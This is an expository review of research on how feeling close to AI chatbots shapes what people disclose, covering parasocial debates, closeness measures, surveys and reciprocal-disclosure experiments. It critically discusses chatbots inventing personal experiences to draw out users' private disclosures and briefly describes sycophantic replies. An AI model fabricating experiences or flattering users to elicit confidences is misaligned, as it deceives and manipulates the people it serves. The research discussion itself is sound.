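# How Closeness to an AI Changes What People Disclose and How Models Respond

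## What does it mean to feel close to an AI?

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Current ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which generate continuations of the text they are given. People use chatbots for practical work, but many also talk to them about quarrels, illnesses and money worries, and some come to regard one as a friend or partner. Several companies sell apps for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI. The term companion-style AI covers these apps and any general-purpose chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. General-purpose chatbots may well be the more common choice. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analyzed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to an AI socially. Three quarters named a general-purpose model as their companion, and a fifth named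 a dedicated app.

Sahandi and Banks recount that in the 1960s, users of a very simple conversational program called ELIZA told it their personal concerns as though it understood them. Today's programs give relevant answers, and many can carry details from one conversation into the next. We can therefore now ask whether feeling close to an AI leads people to tell it more, and whether what they tell it changes how it answers. The vocabulary for both questions comes from the psychology of human relationships, and some of it doesn't fit AI well.

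### Disclosure and intimacy

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information, thoughts or feelings. In their 1973 social penetration theory, the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor described it by its breadth, the range of topics a person talks about, and its depth, how private the talk is. In their account, disclosure usually starts shallow and deepens as a relationship develops. Disclosure can be broad but shallow, as when a man chats to a colleague about football, films and the weather, or deep but narrow, as when a patient tells a doctor only about a drinking problem.

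*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) divides depth into four levels to test chatbots. Its sample lines come from a language model simulating users.

| Depth | Example |
|---|---|
| Public information | "i was actually just looking at some sketches for a new device enclosure" |
| Personal preferences | "i really love that tactile part of the process" |
| Personal meaning | "i'm still trying to figure out if i actually want the spotlight" |
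| Emotional vulnerability | "i genuinely feel like a fraud waiting to be exposed" |

A second language model assigned the levels by rating how much information, thought and feeling each line disclosed. A line reached the top level only if at least two of the three were deep. Under that rule, a bare fact that someone has never told anybody would get no higher than the third level, however hard it was to say. Other researchers would set the threshold differently, so "deep disclosure" does not always mean the same thing across experiments.

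Whether people disclose facts or feelings also matters for closeness. *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) gives "I've had three romantic partners in my life" as an example of a factual disclosure. Its example of an emotional disclosure is someone saying that their last breakup hurt so much that they may never be able to love again. Both are private, but the second gives the listener more to respond to.

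In Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver's 1988 model, disclosure leads to intimacy through the listener's response. One person reveals something personal, and the listener reacts, perhaps with sympathy or a disclosure in return. The speaker interprets that reaction, and the exchange feels intimate if the speaker feels understood, accepted, valued, and cared for. Over many such exchanges, the speaker forms a general sense of how close the relationship is. Reis and Shaver gave the speaker's interpretation more weight than either the disclosure or the listener's response.

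Laurenceau and colleagues tested this with diaries. Students at two American universities filled in a short form after every social encounter of ten minutes or more, rating how much they and their partner had disclosed, how accepted they had felt and how intimate the encounter had been. The first study lasted a week and analyzed 1,494 one-to-one encounters from 69 students. Disclosure on both sides predicted intimacy, and feeling accepted accounted for part of this link. A second study, over two weeks and with broader measures, found that disclosing feelings predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts. These findings are correlations, and only one person rated each encounter. Students who already felt close to someone might have disclosed more and also seen that person as more accepting.

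In this model, the speaker must believe that the listener cares, but the belief need not be true. A chatbot can produce text that reads as understanding, accepting and kind, and the resulting feeling of being close to, understood by and cared for by an AI is called perceived intimacy, whatever the AI actually is. The listener's own disclosures are harder to fit into the model, because a chatbot has no private life to disclose. Experiments are needed to test whether invented disclosures have the same effect.

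### Is the bond parasocial?

Journalists and lawmakers have mostly described closeness to an AI as "parasocial". The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term in 1956 for the encounters of television viewers who felt that they personally knew the people on the screen. These encounters feel like conversation but are "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". Researchers have since distinguished parasocial interaction, which lasts as long as the broadcast, from a parasocial relationship, which persists between broadcasts. Schramm, in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, explains that the encounter is one-sided because the viewer's reactions cannot reach the performer.

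A chatbot breaks that condition because it can "talk back", as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) puts it. Popular usage has extended the term to AI anyway. In September 2025, the Cambridge Dictionary widened its definition of "parasocial" to include AI, Smithsonian Magazine reported, and then chose it as word of the year. The University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025) gives the new definition, which lists an artificial intelligence with celebrities a person has never met and characters in books.

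Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) make the fullest argument for the term "parasocial" in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*. They argue that conversation depends on shared reference points and aims. A chatbot strings together likely words without grasping the situation, so an apparent dialogue is two one-way streams, and the user unknowingly supplies the context that makes them fit. They also argue that a celebrity earns money from fans and can lose them by disappointing them, so both sides have a stake in the relationship. A fictional character has no stake and no responsibilities, and the same may be true of a chatbot that takes on a social role.

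The first of these arguments is weaker than it used to be. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an agent that Borges built on Anthropic's Claude. Liv telephoned a restaurant, noticed that the hostess had misheard a name, corrected it and confirmed the booking within three minutes. It is hard to call that a stream of words with no grasp of the situation. The argument about stakes, however, does not depend on what the model can do. Borges also put Liv into group chats, and one friend was hurt when the agent failed to react to a photograph of her baby. Although no friend had ignored the picture, she felt much as she would have if one had.

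For that reason Borges and Gill keep the word, with a warning. They write that an agent that responds and remembers gives the user far more than a television presenter can, but the user still grants social standing to something that cannot grant it back. They also want to preserve the link with earlier research, such as studies of people who grieve when a company shuts down an AI companion. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay with chatbots, suggests that the illusion of reciprocity may make these bonds stronger than bonds with broadcast personalities. Some participants had missed real-life engagements to stay on the site.

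Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, wants researchers to drop the term "parasocial" altogether, arguing that Horton and Wohl's criteria do not fit relationships with AI. According to Banks, the exchange is not one-sided, since each turn depends on the one before, and the machine does not control it alone. The messages are real, and the user is not entering someone else's story. Users put in effort, and many agents adapt to them over time. Banks points out that parents and children are also unequal, in reply to the objection that the relationship is unequal. Banks also rejects the claim that users are taken in by a fiction, because people with AI companions generally know they are talking to a machine and allow for it. Banks adds that if projecting an inner life were enough to make a relationship parasocial, our relationships with dogs would qualify.

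Liu (2025), in *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?*, reviewed studies that apply the concept of parasocial interaction to AI and found that researchers tend to misunderstand it, particularly on reciprocity. Liu recommends using the term only within its original scope.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as reciprocity. Banks means any exchange in which each party's move depends on the other's, and concedes that this definition is minimal compared with older ones that include understanding and obligation. By that standard, a chess program reciprocates. But most people who wonder whether a friendship is mutual want to know whether the other party would mind losing it. The comparisons with children and dogs do not help here, because a child and a dog both have a great deal to lose. A chatbot has no acknowledged stake in the relationship.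 The company that runs it does, but the user does not feel close to the company. So "parasocial" describes fairly well who has something at risk, though it describes the conversation poorly. Banks also complains that the label brands users as deluded and invites others to dismiss their experience. That complaint is about the word's effects, and it could be right even where the word is accurate.

One alternative is attachment, a lasting bond in which a person seeks comfort from another party and is distressed by losing it. Psychologists first developed the idea to describe infants and their caregivers, then extended it to adults. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) applies it to chatbots, citing interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to the app every day, some of whom kept it open while they worked. The term has the advantage of leaving open whether the AI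 reciprocates, but it fits only the stronger bonds. Another alternative is machine companionship, the term Banks prefers, which means a coordinated connection that lasts, feels good and is worth having for its own sake. Banks and Li (2025) point out that companionship between people can also be one-sided, so this term doesn't settle whether the AI reciprocates either.

*Companion AI and Ethical Design* (Vidler and Middleweek, 2026) objects to the terms "artificial intimacy" and "pseudo-intimacy" because they imply from the outset that the bond is inferior, and proposes "Intimate AI" instead. Having so many labels is also a problem. *The Changing Nature of Human-AI Relations* (Breckner, Neumayr and colleagues, 2025) warns of "jingle and jangle fallacies", in which researchers use one word for different things, or different words for the same thing, and then misjudge whether their findings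 agree.

### How researchers measure closeness

The most common measure of closeness is the Inclusion of Other in the Self scale. Participants see seven pairs of circles representing themselves and the other party, each pair overlapping more than the last, and pick the pair that best matches the relationship. The scale takes seconds to complete and works for a spouse, a colleague or a chatbot, but it reduces the relationship to a single answer at one moment.

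Longer questionnaires measure separate parts of closeness. In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) wrote 44 statements beginning "My connection with" and the companion's name, then looked at which ones people tended to endorse together. Twelve statements remained, in two groups. Seven concern whether the exchange feels enriching and purposeful, and five concern whether the user and AI feel in step. Other researchers measure trust, attachment, love or loneliness with scales that psychologists wrote for human couples and friends, and *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) adds another scale made for AI.

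How a study measures intimacy can determine its result. Huang and Lan (2025), in *Personality Meets the Machine*, studied Chinese users of companion apps and measured intimacy as the sum of five parts: trust, attachment, self-disclosure, rapport and addiction. This is a reasonable way to describe a relationship, but it can't show whether intimacy leads people to disclose, because people who confide more score as more intimate by definition.

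Questionnaires can also reveal unexpected combinations of responses. Sahandi and Banks grouped their 467 users by similarity across five measures, including the circles, the two companionship scores and a scale for how far users believe the AI can feel. The five resulting groups ranged from people who treat the AI as a useful object to people who have an intimate bond with it. Practical and emotional use rose together, and users could feel deep companionship without attributing a mind to the AI. The sense of being connected and cared for rose steadily from group to group but was only weakly related to loneliness.

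Self-reports are imperfect because people forget, tidy up their accounts, and may play down a bond that embarrasses them. To limit errors of memory, Laurenceau and colleagues excluded 19 participants who admitted filling in more than a quarter of their diary forms from recall. A typical chatbot survey, by contrast, asks for a general impression of a relationship that has lasted a year or more. The answers also don't show what the person disclosed or what the AI wrote back.

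Transcripts show both, and researchers can code them turn by turn for depth, but they are hard to get. Vidler and Middleweek say the transcripts users volunteer lean toward the sensational, so they looked for closeness in complaints instead. They collected 14,081 posts and comments made on a Replika forum between 2017 and the start of 2021 that contained words such as "glitch" and "not working", reasoning that people reveal what they expected from a relationship when it breaks. Half contained intimate language. The approach is clever, but the count is probably too high because it relies on keywords, and the most frequent, "I love", would also match a user who loves the new update. Transcripts and forum posts also have a limit that questionnaires don't, because they record only what someone typed, and people can type warmly without feeling much.

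### How common it is

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, has the most useful recent figures. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov screened a sample of American adults who use the internet. About 27% had turned to a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven personal purposes, such as discussing feelings, getting relationship advice or easing loneliness.

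That headline is easy to misread because one of the seven purposes was amusement, which was by far the most common. Of the group, 66% had used a chatbot for amusement and 9% for romantic chat. The center then asked 1,000 of these users more questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Of these, 31% called the AI a friend, 15% said it was more complicated than that, and 53% said it was not a friend. A little over a third felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. If they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. When asked whom they would rather talk to, 59% preferred friends and family and 11% preferred the AI.

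Assuming that nobody outside the group feels close to a chatbot, these answers imply that about 8% of all adult internet users consider an AI a friend and between 6% and 7% would miss it badly.

More people confide in an AI than consider one a friend. In the same survey, 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, which comes to roughly one in ten American internet users. Some of them disclose very personal things without feeling close to the AI. One respondent vents suicidal feelings to a chatbot because it neither judges nor acts on them, but said, "I don't feel a relationship with it."

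In China, Huang and Lan surveyed 103 active users of companion apps such as Doubao and Xingye and interviewed eight who had scored high on intimacy. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, a news account of the study (Petrova, 2025), reports that average scores for emotional closeness were fairly low even among these users. The relationships were sustained mostly by trust that the app would not judge users or leak their secrets, and by what the researchers labeled addiction but understood largely as daily habit. Several participants found the chatbots stiff and repetitive, and one likened them to a customer service script. With only 103 people from one country, the averages may not apply elsewhere, and better models may have since reduced the stiffness.

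How close people feel to an AI also depends on the product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that Replika users, asked to rate their closeness to various people and things, rated their companion above everyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users, asked a similar question, rated the assistant below every human relationship on the list. Part of that gap must come from who downloads a companion app. Still, a single figure for all "AI users" will hide a minority whose bond is very strong.

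### What the model has to go on

A language model's information about a user comes only from its context, which is all the text it receives before it answers. That text includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far and, in products with a memory feature, a memory profile, which is a stored summary of the user that the software adds to later conversations. The underlying model, which serves other users at the same time, does not ordinarily change as a result of talking to someone. If the profile is lost, the model responds to someone who has used it for two years as it would to a new user. Liv's memory was also outside the model, in a store that belonged to Borges and could hold messages and photographs from his friends for later sessions. Banks's claim that both parties to the relationship develop therefore needs qualifying, because most of the development on the machine's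 side consists of stored notes. Rapport, the warmth and familiarity that build up over a conversation, reaches the model as words in the context. So does the user's mood, if the user has expressed it or the software has recorded it.

An answer that draws on such material can go wrong through sycophancy. A sycophantic model agrees with users, flatters them or goes easy on them when it should correct or criticize them. That condition matters because acceptance also helps a person feel close to a listener. Suppose a woman confides that jealousy has driven her to read her partner's messages. A reply can take the jealousy seriously and still tell her to stop reading them, whereas a sycophantic reply would defend the reading. One of the benchmarks Banks surveys counts validating a user's emotions as sycophancy in itself, so it would flag both replies. Users seem able to distinguish validation from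 excessive agreement, at least in general terms. In the Elon survey, 55% said that AI validates their feelings, and 35% said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

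## Do people confide more in a machine that confides in them?

When one person says something personal, the other tends to answer with something about as personal. Psychologists call this reciprocity, and it is one of the ways strangers become friends. Chatbot designers have used it by writing programs that talk about their own opinions, moods and troubles. People seem to tell these programs a little more, but they do not always feel closer to them as a result.

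### Reciprocity between people

In 1994 the psychologists Nancy Collins and Lynn Carol Miller pooled earlier research on disclosure and liking. They found that people like those who disclose to them, disclose more to those they already like, and come to like someone more after disclosing to that person. Because of this last effect, even a listener who does very little can gain affection.

Taking turns seems to increase liking beyond the effect of both people disclosing. Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013), in *Taking turns*, varied whether disclosure between new acquaintances was reciprocal, and found that reciprocal disclosure led to more liking. *The benefits of turn‐taking reciprocal self‐disclosure in get‐acquainted interactions* describes a stricter comparison. Some pairs took turns disclosing throughout two conversations. In other pairs, one person disclosed while the other listened,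 and they swapped roles for the second conversation. Everyone had disclosed and listened by the end, but the pairs who took turns reported more attraction, especially after the first conversation.

The best-known method for making strangers feel close comes from Aron, Melinat and colleagues, in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997). During a session of a large psychology course, they paired 100 students with partners they did not know. Each pair received an envelope with three sets of twelve slips and instructions saying their task was "simply to get close to your partner". One partner read a slip aloud and answered it, then the other answered it, and they alternated who went first. After 15 minutes the experimenter moved everyone on to the second set, and after another 15 to the third, so that even slow pairs reached some of the most personal questions. At the end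 the partners moved apart and filled in questionnaires alone.

The first set of questions starts by asking whom you would invite to dinner and later asks you to tell your life story in four minutes. The second asks for your most treasured memory, your most terrible one, and how you feel about your relationship with your mother. The third asks when you last cried in front of someone and whose death in your family would disturb you most. The last slip tells you to share a personal problem, ask your partner for advice, and ask how you seem to feel about the problem.

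Other pairs followed the same routine with 36 small-talk slips, on subjects such as digital watches and artificial Christmas trees. Aron and colleagues scored closeness out of seven by averaging the overlapping-circles scale with two rating questions. The pairs with personal questions averaged 4.06 and the small-talk pairs 3.25, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. In further experiments, they varied whether partners agreed on important issues, whether they expected to like each other, and whether the instructions made closeness the goal. None of these made a significant overall difference.

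Both groups took turns, so the experiment tested the effect of more personal talk rather than of turn-taking. But the exercise involved more than disclosure. On several slips, partners had to say what they liked about each other, and the last slip called for advice and understanding. Some of the closeness may therefore have come from praise and attention, as Reis and Shaver's model would predict.

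Aron and colleagues asked whether the closeness was real and answered "Yes and no." They thought it felt similar to closeness in ordinary relationships, but doubted that 45 minutes could produce loyalty, dependence or commitment. About seven weeks after one of the later experiments, they heard from members of 58 pairs, of which 57% had talked again and 35% had done something together. There was no comparison group, and classmates might have done as much without the experiment.

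### Machines that go first

Long before chatbots could hold a conversation, Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested whether people disclose more to a computer that discloses first. The computer asked people personal questions, and in some versions it displayed a fact about itself before each one. For example, one message stated that few users needed the computer's full speed, so it was rarely used to its potential, and the next question was about the person's biggest disappointment in life. People were more likely to reveal intimate information when the computer went first, and when the questions moved gradually from casual to intimate. In a second experiment, Moon found that such exchanges also affected people's later behavior as consumers. A company that wants its customers' details can therefore have its software disclose something first.

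The computer's disclosures were about hardware. Twenty years later, in *Dialoging Resonance*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021) compared disclosures of the kind people make. They recruited 372 self-described movie lovers online, and each chatted with a bot about films and the COVID-19 pandemic for about half an hour in total. Everyone discussed the same subtopics, but each of four groups had a bot that talked about itself differently. The factual bot mentioned only things it had supposedly done, such as watching *Titanic*. The cognitive bot added opinions, and the emotional bot added feelings as well. The adaptive bot began with facts and made deeper disclosures only after the user had.

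Liang and colleagues measured what users disclosed by training a language model to sort each user turn into the same levels. Users expressed opinions and feelings more often, and wrote longer answers, after the bot had disclosed something deeper. They wrote an average of 6.7 words about films and 9.7 about the pandemic after a factual remark, compared with 8.9 and 12.4 after an emotional one. Users' most common level was usually one or two steps below the bot's.

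This is rather weak evidence of reciprocity. People can't confide much in twelve words, and the classifier counted exclamation marks and words like "wow" as emotional disclosure, so a user who merely wrote in a livelier way would appear to be confiding more. The bots with deeper disclosures also wrote longer messages, which may have prompted longer answers whatever they contained. The researchers also analyzed many turns from each person as though they were independent, which makes the pattern look more certain than it is.

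More surprisingly, users rated the adaptive bot less warm than the emotional bot on both topics, even though its caution resembles good manners. Liang and colleagues suspect that it seemed passive because it waited for users to open up first. They recommend that designers have bots start with deeper disclosures instead.

Lee (2021) ran a tougher test in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*. For three weeks, 47 university students in Japan wrote a daily journal entry with a chatbot. Every other day, it also asked them sensitive questions, such as whether anyone had ever abused them and how they would prefer to die. Two groups also made small talk with the chatbot, which disclosed a little about itself to one group and a lot to the other. It disclosed nothing to any group during the sensitive questions, so any effect had to carry over from the small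 talk.

Both groups that had small talk disclosed more feelings when answering the sensitive questions than the third group, though the gap appeared only in the second week. But the third group is a poor baseline because it had no small talk. One of its members found the bot "a little impolite", and another compared it to a daily survey. The fairer comparison is between the two groups that did chat, where students with the more open bot wrote longer answers to the sensitive questions but did not disclose significantly more feeling.

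Intimacy shifted more clearly, rising from 4.9 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale between the first and third weeks among students with the most open bot. The smaller rises in the other groups were not significant. These figures are rough because each group had only about 16 students, but the timing suggests that a single-session study may miss much of a disclosing chatbot's effect.

### When the disclosure backfires

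Other experiments have had mixed results. *You Go First* (2023) reports a Tilburg University experiment with 86 people in which a person behind the scenes played the part of the chatbot (the Wizard of Oz method). Participants trusted the chatbot more and found it more empathetic when it answered their disclosures with its own, but they did not feel more friendship toward it. Friendship may take longer to develop than trust, but trust also requires less, since people can trust a good bank clerk without considering them a friend.

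In *I'm Hurt Too* (2023), researchers built a chatbot that could claim painful experiences and emotions of its own. They wanted to support people who were talking about painful experiences, and they reasoned that a listener's sympathy helps only if the speaker believes it is real. Twenty-one Korean speakers in their twenties each had one conversation with a version that disclosed nothing, a little or a lot, and were then interviewed. The disclosures helped people trust the chatbot, and people enjoyed the conversations and felt some relief. Intimacy was harder, because people had firm ideas about what a chatbot can feel, and some felt the uncanny valley, the unease that something almost human can provoke. The interviews show how users reason about such claims, but the sample is too small to show how large the effects are.

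Shan (2025) found the opposite effect in *Designing Mental Health Chatbots*. The 94 participants played a stressed student and rated how willing they would be to talk about their fears, feelings and relationships. A chatbot that wrote "I've felt overwhelmed during exams too" made them less willing than one that stuck to facts or one that disclosed nothing. Shan suggests that the feelings came across as inauthentic. The evidence is weak because the participants were acting, the software wrote their replies for them, and the paper, a bachelor's thesis, describes its design in two incompatible ways. But the result fits what the Korean interviewees said. People may accept a chatbot's claim to have a favorite film genre but object when it claims to have taken an exam.

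### A human partner for comparison

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues compared a disclosing chatbot with a disclosing person, which none of the experiments above did. They ran two randomized studies with 492 students in Germany, using a version of Aron's procedure cut to eight questions. Participants typed their answers over about 15 minutes. Some got small-talk questions, and others got personal ones, such as what their most treasured memory was or what they valued in a friendship.

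The researchers had prepared all the partners' answers in advance, so no partner responded to anything a participant wrote. Six sets of answers came from real students who had answered the questions in a laboratory. The other six came from Google's PaLM 2, an early language model. In February 2024, the researchers prompted it to invent six typical students and answer as them, without asking for openness or warmth. Participants typed an answer to each question and then read their partner's answer, which appeared after a random delay to make the exchange seem live.

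In the first study, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. Afterward they rated their closeness on a nine-step version of the overlapping circles, with these averages:

| | Answers by people | Answers by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Personal questions | 3.85 | 4.48 |

When the questions were personal, participants felt closer to the AI's characters than to real students. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation, and whether the AI or a student wrote the answers explained roughly 3% of the variation in closeness. With small talk, participants felt closer to the real students, but chance could explain that difference. Across both kinds of question combined, closeness to the AI and to people was practically the same.

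Personal questions produced hardly more closeness than small talk overall (4.17 against 4.06 in the table), although the same contrast had a large effect in Aron and colleagues' 1997 study. The students in 1997 sat face to face, had three times as long, and received compliments and advice, whereas the German students described what mattered most to them and got no reaction. If disclosure leads to intimacy through the listener's response, it makes sense that the effect shrank when the researchers removed that response.

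Kleinert and colleagues conclude that the AI's personal answers did better because its openness encouraged participants to open up, which brought them closer. They measured disclosure with software that calculates the proportion of words about the self, emotions and social life. The AI's answers scored 38 and the real students' 32, and participants felt closer to partners with higher scores (a correlation of 0.24). Participants also disclosed slightly more when the AI had written their partner's answers, scoring 34.8 against 33.3, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. The researchers add that people hold back with strangers because strangers may respond coldly or use what they hear against them, whereas an AI has nothing to protect.

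The last step of that explanation is weakly supported, because how much participants themselves disclosed did not significantly predict how close they felt. The earlier steps rest on only twelve sets of answers, and the AI's six scored higher as a group, so any other difference in the AI's writing, such as smoother prose or a more cheerful tone, could have produced the same correlation. Counting words is also a crude way to measure confiding, since "I love my family and my friends" would score very high but reveals almost nothing.

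In the second study, Kleinert and colleagues gave the personal questions to 170 more students and told them that their partner was an AI, though about half of them were reading answers written by people. They compared this group with the 164 students from the first study who had answered the same questions and believed their partner was human. The AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Closeness still rose by about one step on the scale during the exchange among students who believed they were dealing with an AI, compared with 1.2 steps among the others.

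People wrote less when they believed they were writing to an AI, averaging 182 words compared with 198 for a person. Their disclosure scores, which measure how personal the writing was, were almost identical. Because the score is a proportion, the shorter answers contained about 8% less disclosure in total. Kleinert and colleagues take the shorter answers as a sign of lower motivation.

The paper's full title ends "but only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than the results support. It would be supported if the AI label had reduced closeness more for the AI's answers than for the real students' answers, but the difference between those reductions was not significant. The studies show that labelling answers as AI reduces closeness somewhat, whoever wrote them. It is still unclear whether the AI keeps any advantage once people know it is an AI.

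Today's chatbots might be better or worse at getting people to confide. They are far more capable than PaLM 2 and respond to what the user has just written, which ought to help, but they do not usually present themselves as students with childhood memories. The researchers excluded anyone with mental health difficulties or in therapy, and such people may have more reason than most to confide in a chatbot.

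### Why would it work on a machine?

It is odd that a chatbot's disclosures have any effect on how much people confide, since it risks nothing by making them. A person who confides in return shares the risk that the first person took.

One explanation, known as Computers Are Social Actors, is that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, because features such as language and turn-taking trigger responses they learned with other people. The communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues argued for this view in the 1990s. It accounts well for Moon's results, but it fits less well with evidence that users do think about what they are talking to. They write less to a partner labeled as an AI, and some recoil when it claims feelings they believe it cannot have.

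People can confide in a machine without believing that it has feelings. Nobody had to think that a desktop computer was sad about its unused speed to confide in it, and the German students' answers were just as personal when they thought an AI would read them. Belief may still encourage disclosure. The designers of the chatbot in *I'm Hurt Too* started from that idea, and their interviewees' doubts about the chatbot's emotions did stand in the way of intimacy.

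A third possibility is that the bot's disclosure serves as an example. It would show people what kind of answer is wanted and how long it should be, and it would make a curt reply feel rude. One student who talked with the most open of Lee's bots said, "I felt it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously." Students in all three groups said they were not embarrassed in front of a machine, so a lack of embarrassment cannot explain why one group wrote more than another.

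In one exchange from the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the bot said it had been stuck at its house for a week. "I didn't know chatbots had a house!" the user replied, then described working at the computer, reading, and letting the dog in and out. The user had noticed the fiction, so neither unthinking habit nor belief explains the reply very well. The bot had asked a question and given its own answer, and the user answered it too. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that people can follow the rules of a conversation without being deceived by it.

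On the present evidence, the example set by the chatbot probably explains most of the extra disclosure, while beliefs about the machine matter more for closeness. That would explain why an AI label reduced closeness without making people's answers less personal, and why the Tilburg participants trusted the chatbot more but felt no more friendship toward it. To test this, researchers could have a chatbot tell the same story either as its own or as somebody else's. If people confide equally in both cases, the example alone is enough to prompt disclosure. In a similar experiment described by Lee, Timothy Bickmore and colleagues had virtual characters tell human life stories in the first or third person. Users engaged more with the first-person versions, but that doesn't show they would also confide more.

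### Are invented disclosures honest?

Someone who invented a bereavement to get a stranger talking would be lying, and the stranger would have good reason to feel cheated. A chatbot that claims to have been overwhelmed by exams makes a false statement for much the same purpose. Even cautiously designed chatbots can make false claims like this. Shan's factual chatbot wrote, "I have seen many students feel overwhelmed during exams", which Shan classed as an objective fact, although the chatbot was a scripted program that had never seen a student.

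The usual reply is that users know they are talking to a machine and understand that its stories are invented. Readers of a novel are not deceived when the narrator describes a childhood that never happened. Some evidence supports this view. Bickmore's participants knew from the start that the character was virtual, and according to Lee they reported no feeling of dishonesty when it told a human life story as its own.

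This reply works well for roleplay the user has chosen but less well elsewhere, because knowing that something is a machine does not tell you which of its statements to discount. Lee told participants that the chatbot drew on a human counselor's background and experience. This was a sensible precaution, but it also gave them reason to believe its stories were true of someone. After three weeks one student said, "I felt more intimate with him and knew him better," though it is unclear whom the student had come to know.

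The effect also persists when people know their partner is an AI. In a study by Kleinert and colleagues, participants who were told this still felt closer to the AI after reading its answers, and their own answers were as personal as ever. Unlike a novel's reader, a chatbot's user may accept the story as fiction and still reveal something true and private in return. Knowing that the story is fiction is not enough to make this exchange fair, because fairness depends partly on what happens to the user's disclosure afterward.

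Designers could avoid the problem by having chatbots disclose only what is true. Moon's computer gave facts about its own hardware. A current chatbot could explain what it can and cannot remember, or describe what other people have said about a similar trouble, making clear that the experience was theirs. This might reduce engagement somewhat if Bickmore's results carry over, but it need not reduce disclosure much if people are mainly following the chatbot's example. None of these experiments compared true disclosures with invented ones, so there is no evidence from them yet that chatbots need to invent experiences.

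## Do people confide because they feel close, or because nobody judges them?

Many people confide in chatbots that disclose nothing about themselves, so reciprocity explains only part of what people tell them. One common alternative explanation is that people open up to an AI as they would to a friend, because they have come to feel that it knows them and cares. Another is that they tell a machine their secrets because it can't think less of them, gossip or get upset.

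The closeness explanation predicts that people will confide more in a chatbot with a human name, face or voice, and more after ten weeks than after one. If the safety explanation is right, people will confide more when they are sure no person is listening, they may do so within minutes, and human-like features might even make them more guarded.

The two explanations overlap somewhat. In Reis and Shaver's model, people feel close to a listener partly because they feel accepted, so someone might grow fond of a chatbot because it never criticizes them. Experiments can still test which one leads people to confide.

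### Telling a machine what you wouldn't tell a person

The idea that people confide because nobody judges them is older than chatbots. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes a survey method in which an interviewer asks a question aloud, but the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly that way. A 1996 meta-analysis by Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler found that people also disclose more on computer forms than through traditional methods, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatized behavior. Sealing an answer in an envelope doesn't make respondents feel closer to anyone, so closeness can't be necessary for candor.

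Gratch and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, wanted to know whether people would be as frank with a machine that holds a conversation. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a spoken interview with Ellie, an animated woman on a screen who asked about topics such as sleep and guilt, nodded, and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". They told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled Ellie, and the others that a colleague controlled her from another room and could see and hear them. In both groups, software ran Ellie in some interviews and a person ran her in the rest.

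Participants who thought Ellie was automated reported less fear of being judged and made less effort to look good. Who was really in control made no difference to either measure. The gap in fear was about 0.4 standard deviations, calculated from the group averages (the paper prints 0.75, which doesn't fit them). A second 2014 paper on the experiment, led by Gale Lucas, has become the standard citation for the safety explanation. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) reports that, on video, participants' faces showed more intense sadness when they thought only a computer was present.

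The experiment is good evidence that a hidden observer makes people guarded, but weaker evidence that they would rather confide in a machine than in someone they trust. The participants who thought a human was involved had a stranger, not a friend, watching them from another room. One of them said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The researchers also excluded more than fifty people who gave the wrong answer afterward about who had controlled Ellie, which can leave two groups that differ in other ways.

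Many users today say they confide in AI because it doesn't judge them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked people who use AI for personal purposes, "Do you ever tell AI things that you would NOT tell other people?" The 39% who said yes could then describe what they tell it. Elon University's *From the 2026 survey* (2026) prints many of their answers. Most only name a topic, such as health, sex or money, but more than a dozen mention judgment. Banks made a similar point about the survey to Newsday: "It's not a human, and in many ways that's part of the appeal."

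Other people give reasons for confiding in an AI that have little to do with judgment. One person cries to an AI "instead of bothering my husband". Another, who has bipolar disorder, talks to a chatbot about suicide but doesn't tell family, to avoid worrying them, or a therapist, who might insist on inpatient treatment. That person is avoiding what a listener might do, and would presumably stop confiding in a chatbot that alerted someone, even if it did so kindly.

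One survey response fits both explanations. The respondent had told an AI embarrassing childhood stories because "I was trying to get the AI to understand me better", which sounds like a wish for closeness. But they refused to repeat the stories in the survey because people would read it, which suggests that they also worried about being judged.

The safety users feel is mostly social. In a survey, 73% said they were open and honest with AI, though only 31% had a lot of trust that their conversations with it were private. Worries about the companies behind chatbots are also common. Users seem to worry more about how someone they know would react than about a stranger at a company reading what they wrote.

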